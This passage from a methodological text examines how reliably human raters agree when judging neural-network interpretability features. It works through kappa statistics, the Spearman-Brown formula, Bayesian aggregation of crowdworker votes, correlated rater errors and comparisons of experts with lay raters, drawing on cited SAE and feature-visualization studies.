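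Raters who give scores instead of yes-or-no answers can also differ in how strict they are. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had four people and two language models judge pictures for 100 features of DINOv3, an image model. The features came from a variant of an SAE, and three methods each generated four pictures per feature. The raters saw each set of four together, without the method's name, and scored how clearly the pictures showed a shared concept, from 1 (not visible) to 4 (very clear). The four people's average scores were as follows.

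| Method | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 2.77 | 1.97 | 1.02 | 2.31 |
| DiffExplainer | 1.77 | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.31 |
| EnergyDPS | 2.90 | 2.31 | 3.57 | 2.73 |

All four raters gave EnergyDPS, the study's own method, the highest average score, but they agreed much less about how high the scores should be. The third rater gave almost every set of MACO pictures the lowest possible score, while the first gave the same pictures an average of 2.77, almost as high as for EnergyDPS. The third rater also ranked DiffExplainer above MACO, while the other three ranked it below.

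EnergyDPS leads MACO by an average of 0.86 points across the four raters, but by only 0.30 without the third rater. Its rank as the best method is therefore fairly secure, but the size of its lead depends mostly on that one person. The scores also depend on how well each method draws a feature, so a clear feature may get a low score because the generated picture is poor.

### Free labels

When raters write labels in their own words, someone has to decide whether two labels agree. Suppose the top-activating images for a unit all show dogs, and one rater writes "dogs" while another writes "animals". Both labels fit the images, but "animals" is broader, so the two lead to different predictions only for pictures of other animals.

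One way to score agreement between the labels "dog" and "animal" is to apply both to the same new images. Suppose a test set has 40 images of dogs, 60 of other animals and 100 of scenes without animals. The labels agree on the dogs and the scenes without animals, which make up 140 of the 200 images, or 70 percent, and kappa is 0.40. If more scenes without animals replace the 60 images of other animals, the labels agree on every image and kappa is 1. The score therefore depends on how many test images fit the broad label but not the narrow one.

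In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018) compared annotators' groupings as well as their words. They worked with a network that recognizes bird species. For each of 12 species, they trained a small additional network to reproduce the original network's decisions from five numbers, called X-features. For each photograph, they mapped the regions that had activated the most important X-features, which produced 1,502 maps in all. Five annotators sorted the maps for each species into groups and named the groups, leaving out any maps they could not interpret.

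The annotators largely agreed on which maps to name. On average, two annotators both named 79 percent of the maps that at least one of them had named. To compare their groupings, a program matched one annotator's groups to the other's so as to cover as many of the jointly named maps as possible. When each group could have only one match, the matches covered 78 percent of the maps. When one annotator's group could match several of the other's, they covered 91 percent. Some of the disagreement was therefore about how finely to divide the maps. In one comparison, one annotator's "Open Wing" and "body" groups both corresponded to the other's "Wing".

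Raters agreed less on names than on groups. With one partner per group, the two names meant the same thing for 57 percent of the matched maps, ranging from 30 percent for one species to 98 percent for another. Also counting pairs in which one name covered part of the other, such as "Open Wing" and "Wing", raised the overall share to 97.8 percent. Conflicts such as "Tail" and "Wing" were rare.

The 97.8 percent comes from a lenient rule, though. "Wing" and "Wing and Eye" also count as a match, even though the second name adds a part of the bird. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues conclude that the exact meanings of the names are not consistent enough to trust.

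The 78 percent agreement on groups is not corrected for chance either. If two annotators each split the maps into two groups at random, the program could pair the groups in two ways, and the better pairing would always cover at least half of the maps. Shuffling one annotator's maps among that annotator's groups and running the program again would give a fair baseline.

The study also shows that people can agree with one another about a division that the network does not make. The annotators did not know which X-feature each map came from, and their groupings were more like one another than like the network's division into X-features. Depending on the annotator, only 48 to 58 percent of the named maps belonged to the most common group for their X-feature, partly because people usually made more groups than there were important X-features.

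Zhou and colleagues used a language model instead of human judgment to compare labels. Besides giving a score, each of their six raters wrote a short description of what the four pictures had in common. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, turned each description into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors. The researchers then measured how widely the six vectors spread around their average. In the usual form of such a measure,

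V = Σ wᵢ |tᵢ − m|² / Σ wᵢ

Here tᵢ is the vector for one rater's description, wᵢ is that rater's score for the pictures, and m is the weighted average of the vectors. A lower V means more similar descriptions. V was 0.2505 for EnergyDPS, 0.2643 for DiffExplainer and 0.2917 for MACO.

These numbers are hard to interpret on their own. If all the vectors have length one and the weights are equal, V is five sixths of 1 − c, where c is the average cosine similarity between two raters' descriptions. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) Under these assumptions, c is about 0.70 for EnergyDPS and 0.65 for MACO. But short descriptions of pictures are somewhat similar even when the pictures are unrelated. To show how much of the 0.70 reflects agreement, the researchers would need to calculate the same figure for descriptions of different features,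 but they report no such baseline.

The weights also complicate the comparison, because a rater who scores a set of pictures at 1 has a quarter of the influence of one who scores it at 4. The third person's descriptions of MACO pictures therefore had little influence. A similarity measure does not distinguish a broader description from a contradictory one. "Dogs" may be as close to "cats" as to "animals", although no picture of a single animal fits both "dogs" and "cats".

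Counting only identical labels would avoid these problems but miss most of the agreement. The annotators of BERT's clusters used 174 different labels for 279 clusters. With so many possible labels, two people who understood a cluster the same way would often label it differently.

### What raises or lowers agreement

The same raters can agree closely on one question and poorly on another. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), two annotators evaluated explanations that language models had written for circuits, groups of connected components that carry out a task inside a network. Kappa was 0.96 on the yes-or-no question of whether the model had got the task right. On three-point scales, weighted kappa was 0.80 for the quality of the description and 0.46 for whether a proposed experiment fully tested the hypothesis. The last rating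 depends on what an annotator considers a sufficient test, and the two annotators probably held different standards.

The researchers resolved such disagreements by using the lower of the two scores. This makes the evaluation stricter but no more reliable, since another pair of annotators might give a different lower score.

In both that study and *From Input to Output*, two annotators judged text that a model had already written. The two in *From Input to Output* must have given the same pass-or-fail verdict on at least 35 of 40 features, since each differed from the automatic system on only two or three. Agreeing about a label that both people have read is different from writing matching labels separately.

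Stronger activations make prediction easier. In the intruder task, accuracy was up to 20 percent higher for snippets from the top tenth of a latent's activations than for those from the bottom tenth. Accuracy averaged 78 percent for the strongest activations, and two people who each score that well must give the same answer on at least 56 percent of trials. At the overall accuracy of 65 percent, that minimum is 30 percent. Accuracy fell less for the clearest latents, staying above 75 percent even for weak activations. In the patch task, workers tended to do better when the two patches differed more in their effects on the unit. A study that shows raters only the strongest examples will probably find more agreement than one that samples the whole range, and the agreement it reports will apply only to those examples.

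Agreement also depends on how clear the feature is, but it can be high both for maps that clearly show something, such as a wing, and for maps that are uninterpretable. In the bird study, the most common outcome was that all five annotators named a map, and the next most common was that none did. Features with a partial or doubtful pattern leave more room for disagreement, so a study with many of them will tend to have lower agreement.

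Raters can also agree on a wrong interpretation of a feature. For one unit in the patch task, workers did clearly worse than chance. Workers who had no idea what the unit responded to would have been right about half the time, so to do worse, many must have followed the same misleading cue.

Finally, researchers often choose features that are easy to judge. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, asked people how closely a new text resembled several snippets that activate a feature. The test included 24 texts that activated the feature and 16 that a model had written for a different feature. Raters called 96 percent of the activating texts "indistinguishable" or "closely related", and none of the others. However, the study used only features with an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9, partly because people find such features easier to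 assess.

That choice leaves out most latents. Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 latents from one large SAE. Only 2,061 had enough activating examples and still responded when the researchers shortened the snippets. Of those, 1,347 scored at least 0.9, so about 13 percent of the original sample would have qualified for the human test. The choice suited the study's purpose, which was to check that generated texts resembled real ones, but the result provides little evidence about how people would judge the other 87 percent.

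Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, also selected features before asking people about them. They trained SAEs on the differences between pairs of chatbot answers, producing features with labels such as "uses emojis". They took the ten features from each of five datasets that best predicted which answer people preferred, and kept the 47 whose effects were statistically significant. Three outside researchers judged whether each label was interpretable, meaning clear, and whether it was helpful. All 47 were interpretable and 41 were helpful by the median of the three answers.

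The median of three yes-or-no answers is the majority answer, so it doesn't show how much the raters agreed. All 47 features would pass if every rater said yes every time, but they would also pass if each feature received two yes answers and one no. In the second case, pairs of raters would agree only a third of the time, and Fleiss' kappa would be −0.5.

Selecting clear features usually raises raw agreement, but it also produces the lopsided answers on which kappa tends to be low.

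## How many raters does a feature need?

In several well-known studies of SAEs, only one person judged each latent, so nobody can calculate how much raters agreed. In a study by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, five people rated 150 latents from the language model Pythia-2.8B, and seven people rated 192 from Gemma-7B. Each Pythia rater judged one latent from each of 30 SAEs, for a total of 150 ratings. For Gemma, six raters judged one latent from each of 24 SAEs and the seventh judged two from each, for a total of 192. There were as many ratings as latents, so apparently only one person rated each latent.

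The five raters in *Jumping Ahead* each judged one latent from each of 81 SAEs, giving 405 ratings. The paper does not report whether they all rated the same latent from an SAE or five different ones, or how often they agreed. This affects the error bars, which treat the ratings as independent. With 135 ratings for each of the three designs, a share near 50 percent would have a margin of error of about 8 points either way. If the raters shared latents and always agreed, each design would have only 27 independent ratings, and the margin would be about 19 points.

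*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* reports 95 percent intervals for verdicts that two of its authors reached jointly. In one layer of GPT-2 Small, they judged 60 percent of 30 latents interpretable, with an interval from 41 to 77 percent. The interval accounts for chance in which 30 latents were drawn, but not for the possibility that two other people would have judged the same latents differently.

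Adam Jermyn was the only rater in Anthropic's 2023 study. He rated blind, and his median score was 12 out of 14 for latents and 0 for neurons. Random rating errors could hardly produce so wide a gap, but the score of 12 depends on one person's standard.

### Later practice

Studies from 2025 and 2026 often use more raters, but they don't always show how much those raters agree. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), the authors and 16 people from outside the field rated features and neurons of an image model as Yes, Maybe or No. The paper compared the two groups' averages, which can match even when individuals disagree about particular features. The authors also labelled about 6,600 features and repeatedly cross-checked one another's interpretations. Cross-checking catches mistakes, but the resulting labels are joint judgments, like the verdicts on attention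 layers.

Other studies collect human judgments mainly to check a language model. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), people and GPT-4o scored the same 100 features from 1 to 5 and gave identical scores to 91 of them. Two people might agree with each other more or less often than that. People and GPT-4o also sorted the features into four types, such as "one word or its close relatives" and "one concept in different words", and used each type about equally often. These similar totals are weak evidence of agreement, because people and GPT-4o could have produced them by choosing the same type for as many as 94 features or for none.

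*SAEExplainer* (2026) had three annotators use machine-written labels to decide which of two similar texts activated a feature. Each annotator judged 50 features, and with the best labels they averaged 43.67 correct answers, or 131 out of 150 in total. We can't tell from the average whether the 19 errors were scattered slips or came from a few bad labels. If all three annotators judged the same 50 features, the errors could have fallen on 19 different features, or 18 of them could have fallen on six features that everyone got wrong.

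A better example is *From Input to Output*, whose two annotators worked without seeing each other's answers or the system's scores. They agreed on plausibility for 37 of the 40 features (kappa 0.83). They also classified the relationship between the inputs that activate each feature and its effect on the model's output as equivalent, shifted or unconnected, and agreed on only 28 features (kappa 0.58). A single rater's answers would not have shown that the second set of judgments was less reliable.

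### What one judgment per feature can show

Suppose 100 latents get one rating each, and 60 of the ratings are Yes. Perhaps 60 of the latents are clear and 40 are not, and any other rater would have given the same answers. Or perhaps all 100 are equally doubtful, and any rater has a 60 percent chance of saying Yes to each. A second rating of each latent would match the original for all 100 latents in the first case, but for only about 52 in the second. With only one rating per latent, the two cases look the same, and a Yes may reflect the latent or the person who happened to rate it.

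Single ratings are much better suited to comparing two methods. In Rajamanoharan and colleagues' study, every rater judged latents from both the old and the new design, and the researchers paired each rater's scores for the two designs on the same model, layer and site. A strict rater gives lower scores to both latents in a pair, so subtracting one score from the other cancels the strictness. Over 171 pairs, the new design scored 0.13 points higher on average, as reported earlier. For each model alone, the 90 percent interval for the difference included zero, running from −0.07 to 0.33 for Pythia and from −0.04 to 0.29 for Gemma.

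The width of the combined interval implies that the difference within a pair had a standard deviation of about 1 point, on a scale that runs only from 0 to 2. Some of that spread is real, because the two latents in a pair were drawn at random and one may have been clearer than the other. The rest is inconsistency in the raters, and these data don't show how large each part is.

For estimating an average, though, one rating per latent is the most efficient design. Let F be the variance among latents in the score that a very large panel would give them, and E the variance of one rater's error around that score. If a study has N ratings to spend and gives k of them to each latent, then

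variance of the average = (kF + E) / N

This variance is smallest when k is 1. If F and E are equal, using three raters per latent doubles the variance, because the study covers only a third as many latents. The single-judgment studies therefore used their raters' time sensibly for the question they addressed. Their ratings become a problem when someone uses them to decide which latents to trust, or cites the percentage of Yes answers as though any competent rater would have produced the same figure.

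### The gain from each extra rater

When the question is about a particular latent, averaging several ratings helps. Charles Spearman and William Brown each published a formula for the gain in 1910. If r is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of the average of k raters is

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The formula follows from the same two variances. The reliability of one rating is F / (F + E), the share of the variance that comes from the latents. Averaging k ratings leaves F unchanged and divides E by k, because independent errors partly cancel.

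| Reliability of one rater | Two raters | Three | Five | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

Adding a second rater improves reliability more than adding any later one. If a single rater has a reliability of 0.5, the second adds 0.17 to the combined reliability and the third adds 0.08, while going from five raters to ten adds only 0.08. To reach a combined reliability of 0.8, a study needs two raters if each has a reliability of 0.7, four at 0.5 and ten at 0.3. Clearer instructions that raised single-rater reliability from 0.3 to 0.5 would reduce the number of raters needed for each latent from ten to four.

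In *From Input to Output*, the two annotators' weighted kappa for plausibility was 0.84. If we treat that as r, the reliability of a single rater, the average of their two ratings would have a reliability of 0.91. The 40 features were deliberately chosen in set proportions from low, middle and high scores, and such a varied set tends to raise r. A random sample of features, with fewer extreme cases, might well give lower figures.

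A study with one rating per latent cannot use the formula, because it has no estimate of r. Researchers can fix this with fairly little extra work by giving most latents one rating and having a second person independently rate a random subset. They can then use the single ratings to compare methods and the double-rated subset to estimate how reliable any one rating is. The subset should not be tiny, because agreement estimates from a few dozen items are uncertain.

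### Crowdworkers and rare concepts

When a rating task has right answers, researchers can also measure how often raters are wrong and calculate how much combining several votes helps. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) did this for labels of neurons in image classifiers in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*. Crowdworkers saw a label, such as "ground beetle", with 15 photographs, and selected the photographs that showed it, rather than rating the neuron itself. The researchers then correlated the workers' answers with the neuron's activations. To score well, a label has to account for the images on which the neuron is weakly active or inactive, as well as the top-activating ones.

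To find out how often workers make mistakes, the researchers chose five neurons with clear concepts, such as "lizard", and had nine workers label each of 300 images. The workers' answers differed from the images' labels in the ImageNet dataset about 13 percent of the time. The study recruited only experienced workers, with more than 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98 percent.

When a concept is rare, an error rate of 13 percent can make most positive labels wrong. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 images show a lizard. A typical worker would correctly mark 87 of them but would also mark 1,287 of the other 9,900. Only about 6 percent of the marked images would contain a lizard.

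Oikarinen and colleagues compared three ways to combine several workers' votes on an image. Averaging uses the share of yes votes. Majority voting counts the concept as present if more than half the votes are yes. The third method uses Bayes' rule, which starts from how common the concept is and updates that figure with each vote:

odds that the concept is present = b / (1 − b) × ((1 − e) / e)^(yes votes − no votes)

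Here b is the share of images that contain the concept, and e is the workers' error rate. With e at 0.13, each yes vote multiplies the odds by about 6.7 and each no vote divides them by the same amount. For a concept in 1 percent of images, the three methods give these values:

| Votes | Average | Majority | Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One yes | 1 | 1 | 0.06 |
| Two yes | 1 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Three yes | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
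| One yes, one no | 0.5 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Two yes, one no | 0.67 | 1 | 0.06 |

When two workers both say yes, they are thus more likely to be wrong than right, and it takes a fourth yes vote to bring the probability that the concept is present to 95 percent. When two out of three workers say yes, the majority rule counts the concept as present, although the probability is only 6 percent.

In the researchers' tests, however, the Bayesian rule with a fixed starting figure of 1 percent did only slightly better than majority voting, because a correlation ignores scale. With two workers per image, majority voting gives 1 for two yes votes and 0 for one or none. The Bayesian rule gives 0.31 for two yes votes, 0.01 for one and almost 0 for none, which are nearly the majority-vote values multiplied by 0.31. The probabilities matter more to someone who wants to know whether a particular image contains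 the concept.

The Bayesian rule did much better when the starting probability came from SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a text matches an image. It then reached about the same accuracy as the other methods at a fifth of the cost. If SigLIP gives an image a 50 percent chance of showing a lizard, one yes vote raises the probability to 87 percent. Because the result is no longer a purely human judgment, the researchers also reported results with the fixed starting probability of 1 percent.

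### Two raters and 90 images

A given concept is absent from most images, so a small random sample may not include any examples of it. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore favoured images where an unusual activation coincided with an unusual SigLIP score for the label, then weighted each image to correct for its chance of selection. This reduced the number of answers they needed about thirtyfold. Because they chose images this way, many of the images workers saw probably had a better than 1 percent chance of containing the concept, so a yes vote on one of those would be more trustworthy than the table suggests.

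The main study collected answers from two workers on each of 90 images for every combination of neuron and label. A page of 15 images cost 6 cents, so the 180 answers for each combination cost 72 cents, and all 1,000 combinations cost $720. The researchers estimated that the study would have cost $108,000 without their methods. Based on their smaller test, they expected the estimated correlation to be off by about 16 percent of its true value with the fixed starting figure and about 12 percent with SigLIP's.

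For most budgets, two workers per image gave the lowest error with the fixed starting figure, and one worker was enough with SigLIP's. That is fewer than the calculation for lizards might suggest, because the aim was to score a label over many images. A mistake about one image mattered little, and paying a third worker per image would have left money for fewer images. The trade-off is the same as with latents and methods, but one level down, with the neuron's label in place of the method and the images in place of the latents.

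The study compared five methods of writing labels. One that uses SigLIP to choose labels scored highest on both networks, whichever starting figure the researchers used. Its lead in average correlation was larger with SigLIP's figures (0.029 and 0.052) than with the fixed 1 percent (0.021 and 0.028). It may benefit when SigLIP also helps with the scoring, so the smaller leads are the safer estimate.

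### When raters make the same mistakes

The Bayesian calculation assumes that each worker errs at random, with the same probability on every image. If so, three workers will all wrongly say yes to the same image only about two times in a thousand. But some images are harder than others. Workers who don't know what distinguishes a ground beetle from other beetles will probably make the same mistake and say yes to any dark, shiny beetle.

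Suppose that one lizard-free image in ten shows something that looks very like a lizard, such as a newt, and that 85 percent of workers are fooled by it. If workers err on only 5 percent of the other lizard-free images, their overall error rate on images without lizards is still 13 percent. Suppose also that they recognize real lizards 87 percent of the time, as before, with independent errors. The probability that an image contains a lizard is then:

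| Unanimous yes votes | Independent errors | Some images fool most workers |
|---|---|---|
| One | 6% | 6% |
| Two | 31% | 9% |
| Three | 75% | 10% |
| Nine | Over 99.9% | 11% |

More votes soon stop helping because they mostly confirm that the image shows either a lizard or something people mistake for one, without distinguishing between the two. After nine votes, a researcher who knew only the average error rate would be almost certain of an answer that was usually wrong.

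Mistakes can coincide for other reasons too. Many workers may misread an ambiguous label in the same way. Workers who discuss a task or see earlier answers no longer give independent evidence. And if ImageNet's own label for an image is wrong, careful workers will all appear to make the same error.

The Spearman-Brown formula also counts a misreading shared by every rater as variance between latents, so the reliability can approach 1 even if the average rating is wrong about the network. Finding such errors takes a different kind of test.

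The 13 percent figure also comes from concepts that most people know. If workers were wrong 25 percent of the time about a more obscure concept, three yes votes would imply a probability of 21 percent instead of 75, even if their errors were independent. Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that their methods cannot give workers subject knowledge, so crowdsourced scores may favour simple labels over complex ones. They suggest that labels in a specialized field may require expert raters.

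## Do experts judge features differently from other people?

A rater can be an expert in neural networks, in rating features, or in the subject a feature is about, and each kind of expertise helps in a different way. The invented latent from earlier responds to units of measurement after a number, but its strongest examples all come from medical notes. An engineer who trains language models knows that they split words into fragments, so she would not be puzzled to find the latent active on half of "millilitres". Someone who has rated hundreds of latents knows to check the weaker examples before choosing a label, and would probably find the recipes there. A nurse could tell at once that the snippets come from unrelated treatments, so the latent is unlikely to stand for any one of them.

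### Choosing the right image

The most direct comparison concerns knowledge of neural networks. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Judy Borowski and colleagues compared 10 experts with 13 lay people. The experts knew or had worked with convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the kind of image classifier studied, and most of them also knew the technique of generating images that strongly activate a unit. Participants saw reference images for a unit, then chose which of two photographs activated it. Each person made 160 scored choices, and both groups saw the same pictures. The researchers told the lay participants only that a "computer program" had favourite images and asked them to pick another favourite.

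Experts and lay people did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = 0.44). The researchers had expected a difference, and they concluded that future studies might be able to recruit larger groups of lay people instead of experts.

A p-value of 0.44 does not show that the groups are equally good. It means that if they were, samples of this size would still differ by at least this much 44 percent of the time. A study too small to detect a real difference will often give a similar result. The published test statistic, F = 0.6, makes it possible to work out how large a difference the data allow:

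d = √F × √(1/10 + 1/13) = 0.77 × 0.42 ≈ 0.33

Here d is the difference between the two groups' average accuracies, divided by the standard deviation of accuracy within a group. F has no sign, so it doesn't show which group did better. The 95 percent interval for d runs from about −0.5 to 1.2. If the standard deviation were 5 percentage points, the group that did better in this sample could really be anywhere from about 2.5 points behind to 6 points ahead.

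Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.8 large. If the true difference had been that large, a study with 10 experts and 13 lay people would have had only about a 44 percent chance of finding it significant. To show that two groups are practically equal, researchers must choose the smallest difference that matters and test enough people to rule out anything larger. Estimating d to within 0.3 would take about 85 people per group.

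The same experiment clearly showed that photographs were more useful as references than synthetic images (F = 230.2). Every participant worked with both kinds of image, so differences in ability between people cancelled out, which does not happen when one group of people is compared with another.

The task also left experts little room to do better. The two photographs came from opposite extremes of the unit's activations, and participants learned the right answer after every choice. With the largest set of photographs as references, they averaged 91 percent accuracy. Borowski and colleagues also divided the experts by experience, from people who had only worked with CNNs to people who had used synthetic images. With synthetic references, accuracy fell with experience in one experiment and rose in the other. Some of these subgroups had only one member, so neither trend is strong evidence.

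In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Roland Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues compared crowdworkers with the paper's two first authors, who knew the networks and had designed the experiment. The two each answered all 900 questions and were 1 to 6 percentage points more accurate than the crowdworkers. The researchers treat this accuracy as an upper limit on what people can do. If so, the crowdworkers' low scores reflect hard questions rather than carelessness.

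The authors' largest advantage, 6 points, is not negligible in this task, though, because seeing reference images raised the workers' accuracy by only 6 to 8 points. The gap is uncertain, however. In each condition the authors gave 360 answers and the workers gave 900, so chance alone could move the difference by almost 6 points either way.

The workers were not complete novices either. Those who saw references had to answer all four practice questions in a block correctly before they could start, and the study kept only people who passed five checks on attention and effort. A comparison with untrained, unscreened workers might have shown a larger gap. The 13 percent error rate that Oikarinen and colleagues measured also came from experienced workers.

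People without special knowledge also did well with text. The three annotators in *C²R* were recruited from a university and had high-school-level English, and their predictions nearly always matched a language model's. The study had no expert group, but experts could hardly have matched the model much more often.

In all of these tasks, the rater matches new examples with old ones. Raters can do that by noticing that two pictures have the same texture, even if they can't name the texture and don't know how the network produces its activations.

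### Scoring explanations

Expertise may matter more for ratings, because raters decide for themselves what deserves a high score. Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked people with different levels of expertise to score a system that answers questions about the parts of a network. The system stores measurements of each part, such as how closely its activity is associated with smiling faces, and a language model uses them to answer questions like "What does dimension 63 encode?" The system has two versions, one for a model that compresses and redraws photographs of faces and one for a small image classifier. Nine evaluators scored each version from 1 to 5 on seven qualities.

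| Average score | Beginners | Intermediates | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face model, all seven qualities | 4.17 | 4.11 | 3.76 |
| Face model, correctness | 4.29 | 4.23 | 3.63 |
| Face model, specificity | 4.23 | 4.13 | 4.05 |
| Classifier, all seven qualities | 4.40 | 4.00 | 3.75 |
| Classifier, specificity | 4.42 | 4.08 | 3.88 |
| Classifier, trustworthiness | 4.43 | 3.87 | 3.60 |

Experts gave both the face model and the classifier lower average scores than beginners did on every quality. Two language models that scored the same systems gave scores closer to the beginners' scores. GPT-5.1 averaged 4.25 for the face model and 4.27 for the classifier, and Claude Opus averaged 4.60 and 4.52.

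The experts' strictness may be appropriate, as Chouman and colleagues believe, but stricter raters are not necessarily more accurate. In a separate automatic check, the figures the system quoted matched its stored measurements more than 94 percent of the time. The beginners' correctness rating of 4.29 therefore seems more accurate than the experts' 3.63, unless the experts had noticed other kinds of errors.

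The groups were also small. If the nine people were split equally into three groups, each group had three members, and a single expert who scored 1.2 points below everyone else could produce the whole 0.41-point gap between beginners and experts on the face model.

These evaluators also scored written answers, not features. An expert might give a low score because an answer was vague or badly organized, or because she wanted more evidence. The evaluators did not have to work out what a unit's top-activating examples had in common, so their scores provide little evidence about how experts and beginners would do that.

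### Agreement within one point

The evaluators hardly agreed about which answers were better. The average intraclass correlation for a single rater was 0.066 for the face model and 0.060 for the classifier, so only about 6 percent of the variation in scores came from differences between the answers. A study would need to average the scores of about 60 such raters to reach a reliability of 0.8, according to the Spearman-Brown formula.

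Chouman and colleagues argue that the evaluators agreed well in practice, because 76 to 78 percent of pairs of ratings were within one point of each other and the difference between a 4 and a 5 is minor. But people who mostly use the top three scores on a five-point scale will often be within a point of each other by chance.

Suppose two people never read the answers and independently give scores of 3, 4 and 5 with probabilities of 0.25, 0.40 and 0.35. Their average score is 4.10, close to the evaluators' averages of 4.01 and 4.05. The probability that they give the same score is

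0.25² + 0.40² + 0.35² = 0.345

They differ by more than one point only when one says 3 and the other says 5, which has a probability of 2 × 0.25 × 0.35, or 0.175. So they are within one point of each other 82.5 percent of the time.

| | Same score | Within one point |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators, face model | 32.1% | 78.4% |
| Evaluators, classifier | 32.1% | 75.9% |
| Two people who never read the answers | 34.5% | 82.5% |

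The invented pair agree slightly more often than the real evaluators on both measures. The three probabilities are a guess at how people used the scale, but the study's kappas support the same conclusion. Fleiss' kappa averaged −0.022 for the face model and −0.009 for the classifier. Exact agreement was 32.1 percent, and these kappas imply that evaluators would give the same score by chance 33 or 34 percent of the time.

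The researchers also attribute the low intraclass correlations to expertise. Consistent differences in strictness between raters can greatly lower this statistic, as they did in Tinsley and Weiss's hypothetical example of judges rating counsellors.

The effect seems to be small in this study. The paper reports only the form of the correlation that counts differences in level as error, but the group averages allow a rough estimate of the other form. If the scores varied as much as those of the invented pair, whose variance is 0.59, the differences between beginners, intermediates and experts would account for about 0.05 of that variance for the face model and 0.11 for the classifier. Removing them would raise both correlations only to about 0.07. Raters within each group may also have differed in strictness, and removing those differences would raise the correlations further, but that increase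 would not be due to expertise.

The researchers' remaining evidence is their claim that evaluators agreed on which of the seven qualities were strongest. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when everyone ranks a set of things in the same order. W was 0.260 for the face model and 0.083 for the classifier. If nine people ranked the qualities at random, W would average 0.111, so the classifier's figure is below the average expected by chance. The face model's figure is above it, but corresponds to an average rank correlation of only 0.17 between two evaluators. The groups' average scores also rank the qualities differently. For the classifier, beginners scored trustworthiness third highest, while experts scored it second lowest.

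The answers may also have been about equally good, which would have lowered the correlations even for careful evaluators. But that would not show that the evaluators agreed.

In *From Input to Output*, two researchers with experience of SAEs rated the plausibility of interpretations and were within one point of each other on 92.5 percent of features. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.865 and a high weighted kappa, so this near-agreement was well beyond chance. Their experience may have raised their agreement, but so may the deliberately varied set of features, and the study had no inexperienced raters for comparison.

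### Ratings close to the maximum

In a study of recommendation models, kappa was low even though the raters usually gave the same score. *Understanding Internal Representations of Recommendation Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined models that predict which product, film, song or business a person will choose next. The models learned only from records of who chose what, without seeing titles or descriptions. The researchers trained an SAE on the models' representations of users and had a language model, Llama 3, label each latent from five cases that strongly activated it. The labels included one about gluten-free baked goods and one about songs by the Beatles.

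Three recommendation experts then judged 100 labels. They saw each label with the items that activated the latent and rated the match from 1 (irrelevant) to 4 (highly similar). The average rating was 3.89. Cohen's kappa, averaged over the three pairs of experts, was 0.36, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.34.

An average of 3.89 means at least 89 percent of the ratings were 4s, since every other rating is at least one point lower. If the rest were all 3s, two experts would agree on 80 percent of the labels by chance, and a kappa of 0.34 would mean they agreed on about 87 percent. In Chouman and colleagues' study, by contrast, the evaluators gave the same score less than a third of the time.

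*A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) tests medical chatbots. On one quality score, two groups of people gave identical answers 97 percent of the time, but their kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was −0.01 because almost every conversation had received the top score.

The recommendation experts agreed about most labels, but this is weak evidence that they could distinguish good labels from bad ones, because the sample contained few bad ones. Wang and colleagues first had Llama 3 use each label to predict whether its latent would be active in ten new cases, half of which activated it. They showed the experts only the labels with which Llama 3 got at least 80 percent of these predictions right. Between 9 and 23 percent of labels reached that level, depending on the recommendation model and the dataset. Random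 guessing would reach it about 5 percent of the time, so a few of the selected labels may have passed by chance.

The experts also saw the label alongside the items, which may have biased their ratings towards it. Their expertise was in recommendation models, but the labels were mostly about food, films, music and restaurants. Deciding whether three Beatles songs fit a label about the Beatles takes no knowledge of how recommendations work. Without a comparison group of ordinary shoppers or listeners, the study can't show whether the experts' training made any difference.

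### Clinicians and pathologists

Subject knowledge should matter most when ordinary people lack words for what a feature responds to. For *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), four hospital clinicians with at least ten years of experience rated 30 labels that a language model had written for latents in a model that predicts whether patients will die. For each latent, the clinicians and the language model were both given the three measurements most closely tied to it, its association with death and up to ten episodes from patients' records.

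The scale ran from 1, for a completely wrong label, to 5, for one that was accurate and clinically meaningful. The clinicians' average ratings ranged from 4.07 to 4.40, and nobody gave a 1. But they agreed only modestly about individual labels. Weighted kappa between pairs of clinicians ranged from 0.11 to 0.47, and two clinicians' ratings of the same label differed by 0.77 points on average. Two people choosing 3, 4 or 5 at random, with the probabilities used above, would differ by 0.83 points on average.

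The clinicians' average scores suggest that most labels were roughly right, but the clinicians disagreed enough that one clinician's score for a particular label is not very informative. The kappas are also uncertain because there were only 30 labels. Six labels got a score of 2 or less from at least one clinician. Most of the disagreements about these six were over labels that named a specific cause the measurements could not establish, or that described something protective although the patients in the examples had fared both well and badly.

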